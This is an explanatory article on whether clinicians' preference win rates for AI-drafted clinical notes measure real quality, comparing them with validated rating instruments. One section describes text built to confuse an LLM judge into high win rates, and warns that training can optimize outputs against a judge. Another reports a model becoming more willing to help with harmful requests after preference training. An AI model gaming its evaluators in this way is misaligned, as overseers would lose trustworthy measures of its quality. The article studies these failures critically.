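# Checking preference win rates against independently validated measures of quality: the case of clinical notes

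## Preference training, clinical notes and the question of what improved

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce outputs like those that people or other models chose over alternatives. Developers often judge the result by preference too. They ask evaluators to choose between outputs from the new model and an older one, then report the new model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. For example, a company might train its note generator on clinicians' choices and report that clinicians now prefer the new notes to the old ones in 60% of comparisons.

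The company has shown at least that clinicians like the ones it asked prefer the new notes, which matters because clinicians have to sign them. A note can win because it is better, but it can also win because it is short or uses the layout the reader learned in residency, even if it contains a wrong dose that the reader has no reason to check against the recording. The usual conclusion that the new notes are better is therefore only sometimes sound, and checking it requires measuring the same notes a second way. The natural choice is an instrument, meaning a fixed set of rating items with instructions and a scoring rule, that experts built and tested for judging notes in general.

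*Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) comes close to the imagined claim. The team started from LLaMA-2, Meta's open model. After some earlier training, they had physicians mark which of the model's own draft notes they preferred, then ran two rounds of preference training on those marks to produce LLaMA-Clinic. Three physicians rated its notes blind, alongside notes by doctors and by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. In the diagnosis and plan section, LLaMA-Clinic scored about a tenth of a point higher than the doctors on readiness for real-world use, on a five-point scale, and slightly lower on accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggested that physicians may forgive small factual errors in a note that needs less editing. The gaps are too small, and the raters too few, for this to be strong evidence. Still,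 readiness is the criterion closest to plain preference, and it ranked the model and the doctors in the opposite order from accuracy.

Preference also helps decide which models reach clinics. Abridge is a company whose software drafts clinical notes. Before it releases a new model, licensed clinicians compare the model's notes side by side with the current system's, without knowing which is which, according to Oberst, Liang and Lipton's *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*. Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026) says that a model for a medical specialty goes into general release once it consistently beats the baseline on users' star ratings and on how little they edit. The company does not rely on approval alone, because automated checks for misattributed facts and a review by outside auditors come earlier.

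### How preference training works

*From Feedback to Checklists* (2025), which uses data from a company that makes clinical note software, describes 506 pairs of note sections. Each record contains the transcript of a visit, two versions of one section of the note, and a label showing which version the company's clinical experts preferred. At least two raters had to agree on the label.

Developers train on pairs like these by adjusting the model's numerical weights so that, given the transcript, the chosen text becomes more probable and the rejected text less probable. They repeat this over hundreds or thousands of pairs. Older methods first train a separate "reward model" to predict people's choices, then train the generator to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the pairs. Both approaches differ from supervised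 fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good examples and uses no rejected ones.

A preference label records that a clinician chose note A over note B, but not the reason. Suppose the chosen notes have the correct dose slightly more often than the rejected ones, and bullet points much more often. Training then pushes the model towards both, and probably more strongly towards bullet points, because they better distinguish the chosen notes from the rejected ones.

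When a preference-trained model is evaluated by preference, the same kind of judge answers the same question again. A higher win rate on fresh transcripts shows that the model learned the judges' preferences and carried them over to new cases, but not that those preferences reflected the quality of the notes. If clinicians missed invented details when they labelled the training pairs, similar clinicians will probably miss them in the test.

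*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually clear case of this circularity. For one task, summarizing discharge notes, GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and a weaker model, Llama 2, wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' summaries on a five-point scale. Llama 3 averaged 4.11 before training, 4.21 after supervised fine-tuning and 4.34 after DPO. The scores could have risen because the summaries improved or merely because they became more like GPT-4's. Savage and colleagues wrote, in setting out the problem, that it was unknown whether closer alignment with preferences improves summarization or other clinical tasks.

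Clinicians' edits also record what they prefer, since the clinician signs the edited version in place of the draft. There is direct evidence from edits that learning from clinicians can make one measure rise while another falls. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 visits from a deployed product and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the model's input could not support. The clinician might have seen a lab result or spoken to a colleague. The clinician was right to add the fact, but a model that has only the transcript can learn nothing from the edit except to guess.

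To test the effect of training on such edits, Jeong and colleagues simulated them on hospital discharge summaries and fine-tuned three small models on the edited versions. This was supervised training, so the results apply to DPO only by analogy. All three models' summaries came to share more clinical terms with those written by clinicians. But their accuracy scores on the PDSQI-9, an instrument for assessing summaries written by language models, fell, with Qwen 2.5 dropping from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the team removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the gain in shared terms and avoided most of the loss in accuracy. Measuring agreement with clinicians' own summaries would not have revealed this problem with the feedback.

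### What a clinical note is for

A clinical note is a clinician's written record of an encounter with a patient. Many notes follow a format that grew out of a 1969 proposal by the physician Lawrence Weed. It has four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what the examination and tests find (objective), what the clinician thinks is going on (assessment), and what happens next (plan). *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) describes how the note began as a tool for clinicians' reasoning, teaching and communication, then took on many other purposes because of administrative, regulatory and financial demands.

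Readers of a clinical note want different things from it. The author uses it at the next visit to recall their reasoning, and colleagues who never met the patient rely on it to continue the treatment. Payers look for justification of the bill, a court may need evidence, and patients read their notes too. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of clinicians' online discussions, calls this a dual-audience problem because the same note has to serve both a specialist and the patient it describes.

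Hanson, Stephens and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of outpatient clinical notes*, asked 163 clinicians, nurses and other care staff, administrators, and patients at six US military health facilities what makes a note good. All four groups said that a note should be concise, accurate, clear and well organized, and should explain the clinician's thinking. Only clinicians and administrators cared whether the note translated easily into billing codes. Only patients brought up whether it listed their problems in order of priority, and nurses wanted a record of the care and teaching the patient had received. Hanson and colleagues warned that a note that is good for billing may be poor for communication between physicians. A win rate from a panel of physicians does not include the judgments of nurses and other care staff, administrators, or patients.

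### How an ambient scribe drafts one, and how it goes wrong

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the note from it. Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, describes the steps in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). Gordon asks the patient's permission, starts an app and puts the phone on the desk. Speech recognition software transcribes the conversation and separates the voices. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a note in the standard format for that specialty and type of visit. The clinician is supposed to review the draft, correct it and sign it. In early 2026, 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

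Mistakes can enter at each step. Gordon reports that scribes are known to confuse "I do" with "I do not", which is a serious error when a patient is saying whether they have chest pain. In another case, a patient with metastatic cancer did not believe the diagnosis, despite several conversations with doctors, and the scribe's note stated that doctors had misdiagnosed him.

Two kinds of error recur in research on these systems. A hallucination is content in the note that the source does not support, and an omission is relevant content in the source that the note leaves out. A guessed blood pressure is a hallucination even if it happens to be right, because nothing in the recording supports it. Identifying an omission also requires a judgment of relevance, since every useful note leaves out most of what people said. Omissions are harder for a reader to notice than hallucinations, because a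 strange sentence may stand out but nothing on the page shows that an allergy is missing. A clinician comparing two drafts may therefore choose the tidier one without noticing what it left out. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, reports that the few error analyses so far found frequent omissions, and that accuracy fell as visits grew more complex.

### Reliability and validity

The quality of a note cannot be observed directly and has to be inferred from scores. Measurement researchers call a quality like this, which a measure is meant to capture, a construct. In a driving test, for example, the construct is the ability to drive safely, and the measure is the examiner's score sheet.

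Reliability is the degree to which the sheet gives the same result when it should, such as when two examiners score the same drive or the same driver is tested on Tuesday and again on Thursday. For ratings, researchers often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. With an ICC of 0.8, four fifths of the variance in scores comes from differences between drivers, and the rest comes from chance and how strict the examiners are. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, as when two examiners agree closely because they both mark drivers by how confident they look.

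Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. The evidence comes in several forms:

- Content evidence concerns the items. A sheet that covers parking but no junctions leaves out much of what safe driving involves.
- Criterion evidence compares the score with a standard that people already accept, perhaps the driver's accident record over the next five years.
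- Convergent evidence is what researchers look for when no such standard is at hand: scores should rise and fall with other measures of the same ability, such as the instructor's own rating.
- Discriminant evidence shows that scores do not follow things unrelated to the ability. If drivers of expensive cars pass more often whatever their skill, something is wrong.
- Structural evidence concerns how the items relate to one another. If steering and braking scores go together, but neither has anything to do with spotting hazards, then a single total mixes two abilities.

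A win rate is also a measure, so interpreting it as note quality requires the same evidence. Agreement among clinicians about which note they prefer is evidence only of reliability. A bare preference question has no items, so it provides little content evidence, whereas the interviews by Hanson and colleagues give designers of a rating instrument a list of what it should cover. If longer notes won regardless of their content, the win rate would lack discriminant validity, even if the raters agreed strongly.

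### Why clinical notes make a good test, and where the test stops

Few kinds of text offer as many ways to check a win rate as clinical notes do. Clinicians and researchers built rating instruments such as PDQI-9 and QNOTE before language models wrote notes, so nobody chose the items to suit a model's strengths. Qualified raters can also score the notes blind. UW Medicine describes a study in which Veterans Health Administration researchers gave recordings of five standardized visits to 11 scribe products and 18 human clinicians. Thirty raters then scored the resulting notes on a modified PDQI-9 without knowing who or what had written them.

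The recording gives reviewers a source against which to check each statement in a note, which they usually lack for an essay or a piece of advice. *One note in three* (2026) reports such an audit of 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from the same 142 consultations. Even with a recording, people still have to decide what counts as an error. When the review instruction was changed but the reviewing model and the evidence stayed the same, the share of candidate errors that passed verification went from 9.3% to 79.0%.

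Evaluators have made limited use of these advantages so far. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in real clinics and found that they mostly measured time and satisfaction. None reported a structured comparison of how well AI-written and human-written notes preserved the patient's story.

The recording also lacks some of the information that belongs in the note. Wang and colleagues left the objective section out of their task because doctors seldom say all their examination findings aloud during a visit. If a scribe omits a finding that the doctor never said aloud, the note is faithful to the recording but incomplete.

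Clinical notes are also a single genre with expert readers. Clinicians know the subject and are responsible for the notes they sign, so they have more reason to read closely than most people who compare chatbot answers. Even if their preferences track quality, it would be rash to assume that lay readers' preferences do too. Evidence that clinicians' preferences don't track quality would be some reason to worry about preferences in other settings, though a rushed clinician at the end of a shift may not be the most careful reader either.

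The hardest limit is that no visit has a single correct note. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) treats the version the clinician submitted as the ground truth for judging drafts. The unsupported edits that Jeong and colleagues counted make that an unfair standard for a model whose only input is the conversation. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also points out that a draft can capture a conversation accurately and still be clinically inappropriate. In the 200 notes behind *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often shortened, moved or deleted details of a patient's social circumstances, such as trouble with transport. Those details can affect whether a patient gets care, but they also make a note longer and the urgent findings harder to see.

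Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for notes to train on. The reference notes in the public dataset they used varied so much in format and quality that the team's internists agreed on their own "best practice" format, which they conceded might not suit other specialties or organizations. Two quite different notes of the same visit may therefore both deserve the top score. A clinician who has to choose between them will choose by taste, and that choice counts as much toward the win rate as one made because a note gave the wrong dose.

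## How a win rate is computed and what it leaves out

An evaluator computes a win rate for two note generators by running both on the same recorded visits and counting how often clinicians prefer each generator's draft. Several choices in this procedure can change the result.

### From two drafts to a percentage

The choice of visits matters because a win rate is an average over cases. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) define it as the probability that raters prefer one model, averaged over prompts, with each prompt weighted by how much it should count. In their example, raters prefer a model with probability 0.9 on one prompt and 0.6 on another, so its win rate is 0.75 if both count equally. If 0.9 held for routine follow-ups and 0.6 for complicated visits, the same model would have a win rate of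 0.66 at a clinic where four in five visits are complicated.

The evaluator then has to present each pair fairly. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant and asked the public to compare the results. Visitors typed a question, saw answers from two models side by side, and could vote for either answer, a tie or both bad. The site named the models only after the vote. Huang and colleagues discarded votes cast too quickly for the visitor to have read both answers, along with other suspect votes, and kept 1,291 of 1,685. A clinical evaluator needs a similar check, because comparing two full notes takes minutes and a rater can vote in a second without reading them.

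Evaluators also shuffle which system appears on which side, in case raters favour one position. Raters showed almost no such preference in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a public comparison site run by the French government, where the answer in position A won 49.94% of the time (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, *What Wins a Vote?*, 2026). But the *Leaderboard Changelog* (Arena, 2026) records a bias towards the left-hand model in one of the voting formats on Arena, a widely cited public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena.

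That leaves the ties. The usual rule gives each system half a win:

win rate of A = (wins for A + ½ × ties) / all comparisons

When a tie counts as half a win, two identical systems each get 50%, and the two win rates always add up to 100%. In one round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the chip company NVIDIA's assistant was compared 65 times with an assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra. It won 39 comparisons, lost 18 and tied eight. Its win rate is 66% if ties count as half wins, 68% if they are dropped, and 60% if only outright wins count. Zilinskas and colleagues dropped ties. The method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues cannot record ties, because every judgment has to favour one model or the other. Yet in the first round of *RSI Arena*, 22% of the accepted votes had no winner.

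### Scores for many systems

With more than two systems, evaluators usually turn the votes into a score for each. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two systems, and fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Equal strengths give each system a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of 1 gives the stronger system a 73% chance. Leaderboards rescale the strengths to get rounder numbers, and a lead of 100 points typically corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

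The formula assumes that each system has a single strength, which stays the same for every rater and opponent. It also implies that the odds of winning multiply. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), *Preference learning made easy*, if A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B beats C 70% of the time (odds of 2.33), A must beat C about 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5). Real raters need not behave this way. Evaluators also tend to treat every vote as independent when they calculate the margin of error, although one visitor may have cast dozens. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that their margins cannot account for repeat voters.

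### What the percentage loses

Suppose a hospital replaces its scribe and scores the old and new notes from the same 20 visits on a 45-point scale. Fourteen of the new notes score one point higher than the old ones, perhaps because the wording is tidier. The other six score five points lower because they leave out something important. A clinician who always prefers the higher-scoring note will choose the new one for 14 of the 20 visits, a win rate of 70%. But the mean score falls by 0.8 points, since (14 × 1 − 6 × 5) / 20 = −0.8.

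Each comparison counts as one vote, however large the difference in quality between the two notes. The clinician in this example has made no mistakes, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help. At a win rate of 70%, quality has risen on average only if the average loss is less than about 2.3 times the average gain (70 divided by 30). At 90%, the limit is nine times. Losses this much larger than gains are plausible in clinical notes, where most differences between two drafts are small differences in wording and a few are wrong doses.

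A win rate also doesn't show how good either scribe is in absolute terms. If both scribes got worse by ten points on every note, the win rate would stay at 70%. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same limitation because it uses only the difference between two strengths. Huang and colleagues' "both are bad" button collects some of the missing information, and visitors pressed it 129 times in the first round. But the ratings count each of those votes as half a win for each side, the same as a tie between two excellent answers.

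A win rate also leaves out the reasons for the choices, so a gain on one quality can hide a loss on another. In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, each agent received the votes on its own model and trained it further. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points relative to NVIDIA's assistant, but its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how readily a model helps with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Across all ten models, changes in rating had no clear relation to changes on the benchmarks (a correlation of −0.19, which could easily be chance with ten models).

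Averaging over raters also hides disagreement among them. On a panel of ten clinicians, a 70% win rate can mean that every clinician prefers the new note in seven visits out of ten, or that seven clinicians always prefer it and three never do. In the first case, the developer should look at what goes wrong in the other visits. In the second, offering two formats would make more sense.

### Opponents, questions and cycles

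A win rate of 70% against last year's software is a smaller achievement than 70% against notes that a careful physician wrote without hurry. This is easy to forget when a company tests each release only against the previous one, which is a reasonable practice. If three releases in a row each beat their predecessor 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the latest would beat the original 77% of the time. A company can calculate that figure without comparing the two directly, and a direct comparison could give a quite different result.

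A win rate also depends on how the question to the judge is worded. In the automated test AlpacaEval, the judge picks the best output "from a human perspective", which leaves open what the human wants. An evaluator of clinical notes might ask which note is more accurate, which is easier to read, or which the clinician would rather sign. A clinician could answer these differently for the same pair, much as the physicians in Wang and colleagues' study ranked the model above the doctors on readiness for use and below them on accuracy. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret if the report omits the question.

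When groups of raters want different things, there may be no best system. For example, a panel with equal numbers of hospital doctors, specialists and family doctors might compare three scribes, one that writes brief notes, one that writes detailed notes and one that writes plain-language notes.

| Raters | Like best | Second | Like least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors | Brief | Detailed | Plain |
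| Specialists | Detailed | Plain | Brief |
| Family doctors | Plain | Brief | Detailed |

Brief notes get two thirds of the votes against detailed notes, detailed notes get two thirds against plain ones, and plain notes get two thirds against brief ones, even though each rater's preferences are consistent. Each vendor can therefore advertise a 67% win rate by choosing which opponent to report. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would give all three scribes the same score and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, when the actual split in each is two to one.

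### Correcting for length

Raters often choose the longer answer. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the shorter one. Evaluators have tried to remove this effect by calculation, and the best-known attempt is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024).

AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a fixed baseline model, which in 2024 was a version of GPT-4. An LLM judge, also based on GPT-4, compares the two answers and returns the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. It was easy to manipulate by changing how detailed the answers were. The baseline model had a win rate of 64.3% against its own ordinary answers when Dubois and colleagues asked it to answer in as much detail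 as possible, and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction. It adds up three terms and converts the sum into a probability with the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model:

- The model term is the difference in overall strength between the tested model and the baseline.
- The length term depends on how much longer one answer is than the other. It levels off, so that extra length counts for less and less, and its weight comes from the data for each model separately.
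- The instruction term reflects how hard the instruction is for the baseline, because a model may do well on some kinds of task and badly on others.

Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero, kept the other two as estimated, and calculated a new probability for every instruction. The average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate. It estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if both answers had been equally long, although the judge never sees answers of matched length. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% as the prompt changed from concise to detailed. The correlation between the model ranking and Chatbot Arena's human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This rise is limited support for the correction, because it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07) and human voters may like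 length too.

The same calculation would work for clinical notes even if clinicians prefer short ones, because the weight on length can be negative. But it also removes the effect of everything that goes along with length, including things that should count. For example, a note may be longer because it records the patient's allergies. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that their own adjustment can discard information about quality, because length may reflect completeness.

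The estimate also requires both long and short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If one scribe always writes twice as much as the other, no pair contains notes of equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate.

Matching length also leaves other features of style in place. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared continuations of essays, news and other texts by models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. All the continuations were within 20% of the length of a human version, but a commercial detector of AI writing flagged 98.5% of those written after this training and 9.2% of those written before it. Judges may like or dislike that recognizable style, and a length correction will not remove its effect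 on the win rate. The correction also will not detect a wrong dose, because it takes up about as much space as the right one.

### What leaderboards do about style

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied a similar correction to human votes. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the model uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so 20 words against 40 counts as a bigger gap than 500 against 520. The fitted strengths then estimate how the chatbots would compare if their answers matched in style. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena has shown these adjusted scores by default since May 2025. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the features.

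In August 2025, Arena dropped the style correction from its search leaderboard and went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model, after noticing that style had different effects there. In May 2026, it added terms for position and for a bias it had found toward models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena also no longer relies on votes alone. Its Agent Arena leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, uses people's behavior, such as whether they download the files a model made or have to ask again.

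These adjustments can change a ranking a lot. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, length and several features of language, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right because the two measure different things. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's assistant led the one trained by GPT-6 Astra by 93 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 7 after. The adjusted scores are estimates for answers that nobody saw, and people who saw the actual answers mostly preferred NVIDIA's.

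The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that the adjustment fully removes the effect of length. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest rating in the first round, when its median answer was 61 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). After further training, the median was 508 tokens, and the model's deficit against NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style controlled. The longer answers may simply have been better, since they were probably more complete, or the adjustment may have been too small. We can't tell which from the ratings. The estimated weight on length also rose from 0.17 to 0.39 between the two rounds, though both estimates are rough.

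### When the judge is a model

A text can also win an automated comparison by exploiting the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that returned the same text whatever the instruction. Simple appeals such as "Pick me!" won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, but a text designed to confuse the judge reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. That text would have been useless to anyone who asked a question. The length correction, which favoured short answers, had raised its win rate from 76.9%.

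The judge in that experiment was a GPT-4 model from 2023, and this particular trick may not work on current judges. A scribe company is also unlikely to submit the same note for every patient. The result still matters because the judge could prefer a worthless answer to a good one even though its rankings of ordinary models agreed closely with people's. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary outputs may therefore disagree with them on outputs that someone, or some training process, has optimized against it.

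LLM judges also have a reputation for favouring their own writing, which would matter whenever a company uses the same model to write and grade its notes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two. When they replaced that answer with an equally bad one from a different model, the judges chose the replacement, on average, almost as often as they had chosen their own. Uncertainty on hard cases accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, although some real bias remained. This makes self-preference a smaller problem for win rates, but it also means that judges often choose the worse answer when a case is difficult.

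An LLM judge can predict which answers people will prefer and still be a poor guide to whether those answers are better. Huang and colleagues found that WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, ranked their ten models in almost the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.95). But *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures.

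### The case for win rates

Comparing two notes is easier than scoring either one. A strict clinician may give a 3 where a lenient one gives a 4, but a comparison needs only the order of the notes, on which both may agree. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, cite research going back to 1927 for the finding that comparisons give more consistent results than absolute rating scales. Consistency shows only that a measure is reliable, not that it measures quality correctly, but an unreliable measure is of little use. A comparison can also reflect qualities that nobody thought to put on a rating form.

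Zhang and Ranganath go further and argue that all of preference learning should be understood through win rate. They first say that preference data contain a prompt, two candidate outputs, and a label for the preferred one. They then set two conditions for any evaluation of a model that uses such data.

- It must respect preferences. In the simplest case, with one prompt, one output and one fixed rival output, the evaluation has to rise whenever the probability that raters prefer the output rises.
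- It must respect prevalence. Each prompt, each output of the model and each output of the rival has to count in proportion to how often it occurs.

They prove that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it is a form of win rate against the chosen rival. Some forms pass each preference probability through an increasing function before averaging, for example to give more weight to near-unanimous choices. The ordinary win rate averages the probabilities directly. Other common measures, including the loss that developers minimize in DPO, fail one of the conditions, so a model can improve on the DPO loss while its win rate falls.

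The proof seems sound, but its conclusion is that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter "based on preference data alone". It takes the raters' preferences as given, leaves the choice of rival to the evaluator, and does not address whether clinicians prefer the better note. An instrument score or a count of errors adds information that preference data do not contain. The theorem is a good reason to report win rates instead of other statistics from the same votes, but it does not justify leaving out instrument scores or error counts.

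The 20-note example turns out differently under Zhang and Ranganath's definition, which averages the probability of preference instead of the verdict on each pair. Suppose many clinicians judge each pair and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve, with a one-point advantage winning 60% of the votes. A note that is five points worse would then win only about 12%. Averaged over all 20 visits, the new scribe's win rate is 45%, which correctly favours the old one. A win rate can therefore reflect large differences, provided several people judge each pair and the evaluator counts all their votes instead of recording only the majority's choice.

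This works only if the clinicians notice the large losses. If the six worse notes each omit an allergy that the patient mentioned, and there is no recording to check, the clinicians' preferences may split evenly on those six. The scribe that omitted the allergies would then have a win rate of 57%.

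## How instruments for rating clinical notes are built and validated

A rating form with a line for allergies makes clinicians consider allergies, which they may not do when choosing between two drafts. Whether the form's scores are more trustworthy than a preference depends on how its developers chose the items and what they checked the scores against.

Researchers use three instruments in particular: PDQI-9, which rates notes of many kinds; QNOTE, which rates each part of an outpatient note; and PDSQI-9, which adapts PDQI-9 to summaries written by language models.

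### Choosing the items

The first Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, from 2008, had 22 items, most of them single adjectives. Hanson and colleagues report that a small group of hospital clinicians supplied the items. The developers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. The four resulting groups roughly concern structure ("organized", "uncluttered"), clarity and usefulness ("comprehensible", "useful"), content ("accurate", "thorough") and brevity ("succinct", "focused").

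In 2012 the developers cut the list to nine items and called the result PDQI-9. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, reprint the form, which describes an ideal note for each item:

| Item | The ideal note |
|---|---|
| Up-to-date | Has the most recent test results and recommendations |
| Accurate | Is true and contains nothing incorrect |
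| Thorough | Covers every issue that matters to the patient |
| Useful | Is highly relevant, with valuable information or analysis |
| Organized | Has a structure that makes the patient's course easy to follow |
| Comprehensible | Is clear throughout |
| Succinct | Is brief and does not repeat itself |
| Synthesized | Shows that the author understands the patient's condition and can plan care |
| Internally consistent | Has no part that ignores or contradicts another |

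Raters score each of the nine items from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so totals run from 9 to 45. The points in between have no description, so raters have to decide for themselves what a 3 means. All items count equally, so if a note has a dangerous dose error but is otherwise excellent, a rater can give it 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, for a total of 41 out of 45.

The form also includes an instruction to review the patient's chart before scoring the note. The chart review matters most for accuracy and thoroughness, which nobody can judge from the note alone. According to Walker and colleagues, the physicians in the 2012 study had the patients' entire histories and took seven to ten minutes per chart.

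Hanson and colleagues objected that clinicians working in hospitals had chosen the items without patients, nurses or administrators, and that a good hospital note might not be a good outpatient note. Their own interviews laid the groundwork for QNOTE. The people they interviewed named twenty kinds of content that a good note should have, and QNOTE covers twelve of them:

- the chief complaint, the history of the present illness and the problem list
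- past medical history, medications, and allergies and adverse drug reactions
- social and family history, the review of symptoms by body system, and physical findings
- the assessment, the plan of care and follow-up information.

These are the conventional parts of a physician's note. QNOTE therefore has a broader base than PDQI-9, but it has no separate element for some of what nurses and patients asked for, such as infection alerts.

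A QNOTE rater judges each element on several components. In *Comparing audiovisual visit and in-person visit note quality*, which used four of the elements, raters considered whether the history of the present illness had sufficient information and was concise, clear and well organized. For the assessment, they also considered whether the problems were in order of importance. Each component gets 100 if fully acceptable, 50 if partly acceptable and 0 if unacceptable. A history that has sufficient information and is clear and well organized, but is only partly concise, would get three scores of 100 and one of 50, an average of 87.5. The score for the whole note combines the twelve elements on the same scale from 0 to 100.

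Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin, but the draft note has no allergy section. A QNOTE rater has to score that section anyway, and with equal weights, a zero for one of twelve elements lowers the note's score by about eight points out of 100. A PDQI-9 rater might take a point or two off for thoroughness, but only after noticing the gap. Scoring each part separately has a disadvantage, though, because not every note has the same parts. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* chose PDQI-9 over QNOTE for this reason, as its evaluators had to rate notes from several specialties.

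QNOTE is weaker at detecting factual errors. None of the components described for those four elements concerns whether the information is true, so a plan that lists the wrong dose clearly and concisely could get full marks.

The University of Wisconsin and several partners, including the medical-records software company Epic Systems, developed PDSQI-9. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a panel of nine adapted PDQI-9 to summaries that language models write from several earlier notes. The intended reader is a doctor about to see the patient for the first time. Summarizing earlier notes is a different task from drafting a note from a recorded visit, although the two can go wrong in similar ways.

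The panel had three physicians who were also informatics specialists, two software developers, two data scientists, a quality improvement specialist and a computational linguist. They worked in three rounds, following a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise a proposal repeatedly until they agree:

1. They reviewed earlier research, mapped the known weaknesses of language models onto the PDQI-9 items, dropped "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" as covered by other items, and added items for citations and stigmatizing language.
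2. They wrote definitions and scoring instructions.
3. Three senior physicians tried the instrument, and the panel revised it until all three accepted the wording.

The biggest change from PDQI-9 is that most items now have a written description for every score. For thoroughness, a summary gets 3 if it has one "pertinent" omission, meaning one that could directly affect a decision about care, and 1 if it has more than one. Leaving out a consultant's recommendation that the family doctor order a bone density scan is a pertinent omission, because the family doctor has to act on it. If the consultant ordered the scan instead, the omission is only "potentially pertinent". For accuracy, one major falsehood lowers the score to 2. These descriptions make it harder for a rater to reward a summary just for reading well, though the rater can still misjudge what is pertinent.

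Accuracy also has a narrower meaning in PDSQI-9 than in PDQI-9. If a doctor wrote something wrong in the original note and the model repeats it, the PDSQI-9 instructions do not treat this as an error. This is a fair way to judge the model, but a summary can score 5 for accuracy and still mislead the next doctor.

### Whether the items go together

Developers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the scores on different items rise and fall together. For an instrument with k items:

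alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

When items are positively correlated, total scores vary more than they would if the items were uncorrelated, and alpha measures that extra spread. Alpha is 0 if the items are uncorrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the items' variances, and 1 if each note gets the same score on every item.

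PDQI-9's alphas in 2012 were between 0.87 and 0.94. For nine items with similar variances, this corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.43 to 0.64. The items may correlate because careful writers produce notes that are accurate, well organized and succinct. Raters could also be forming an overall impression first and letting it influence every item, which psychologists call a halo effect. Alpha can't be used to tell which explanation is right. When Walker and colleagues had pairs of emergency department staff score the same notes, alpha was 0.93, but the correlation between the two raters' totals was only 0.07.

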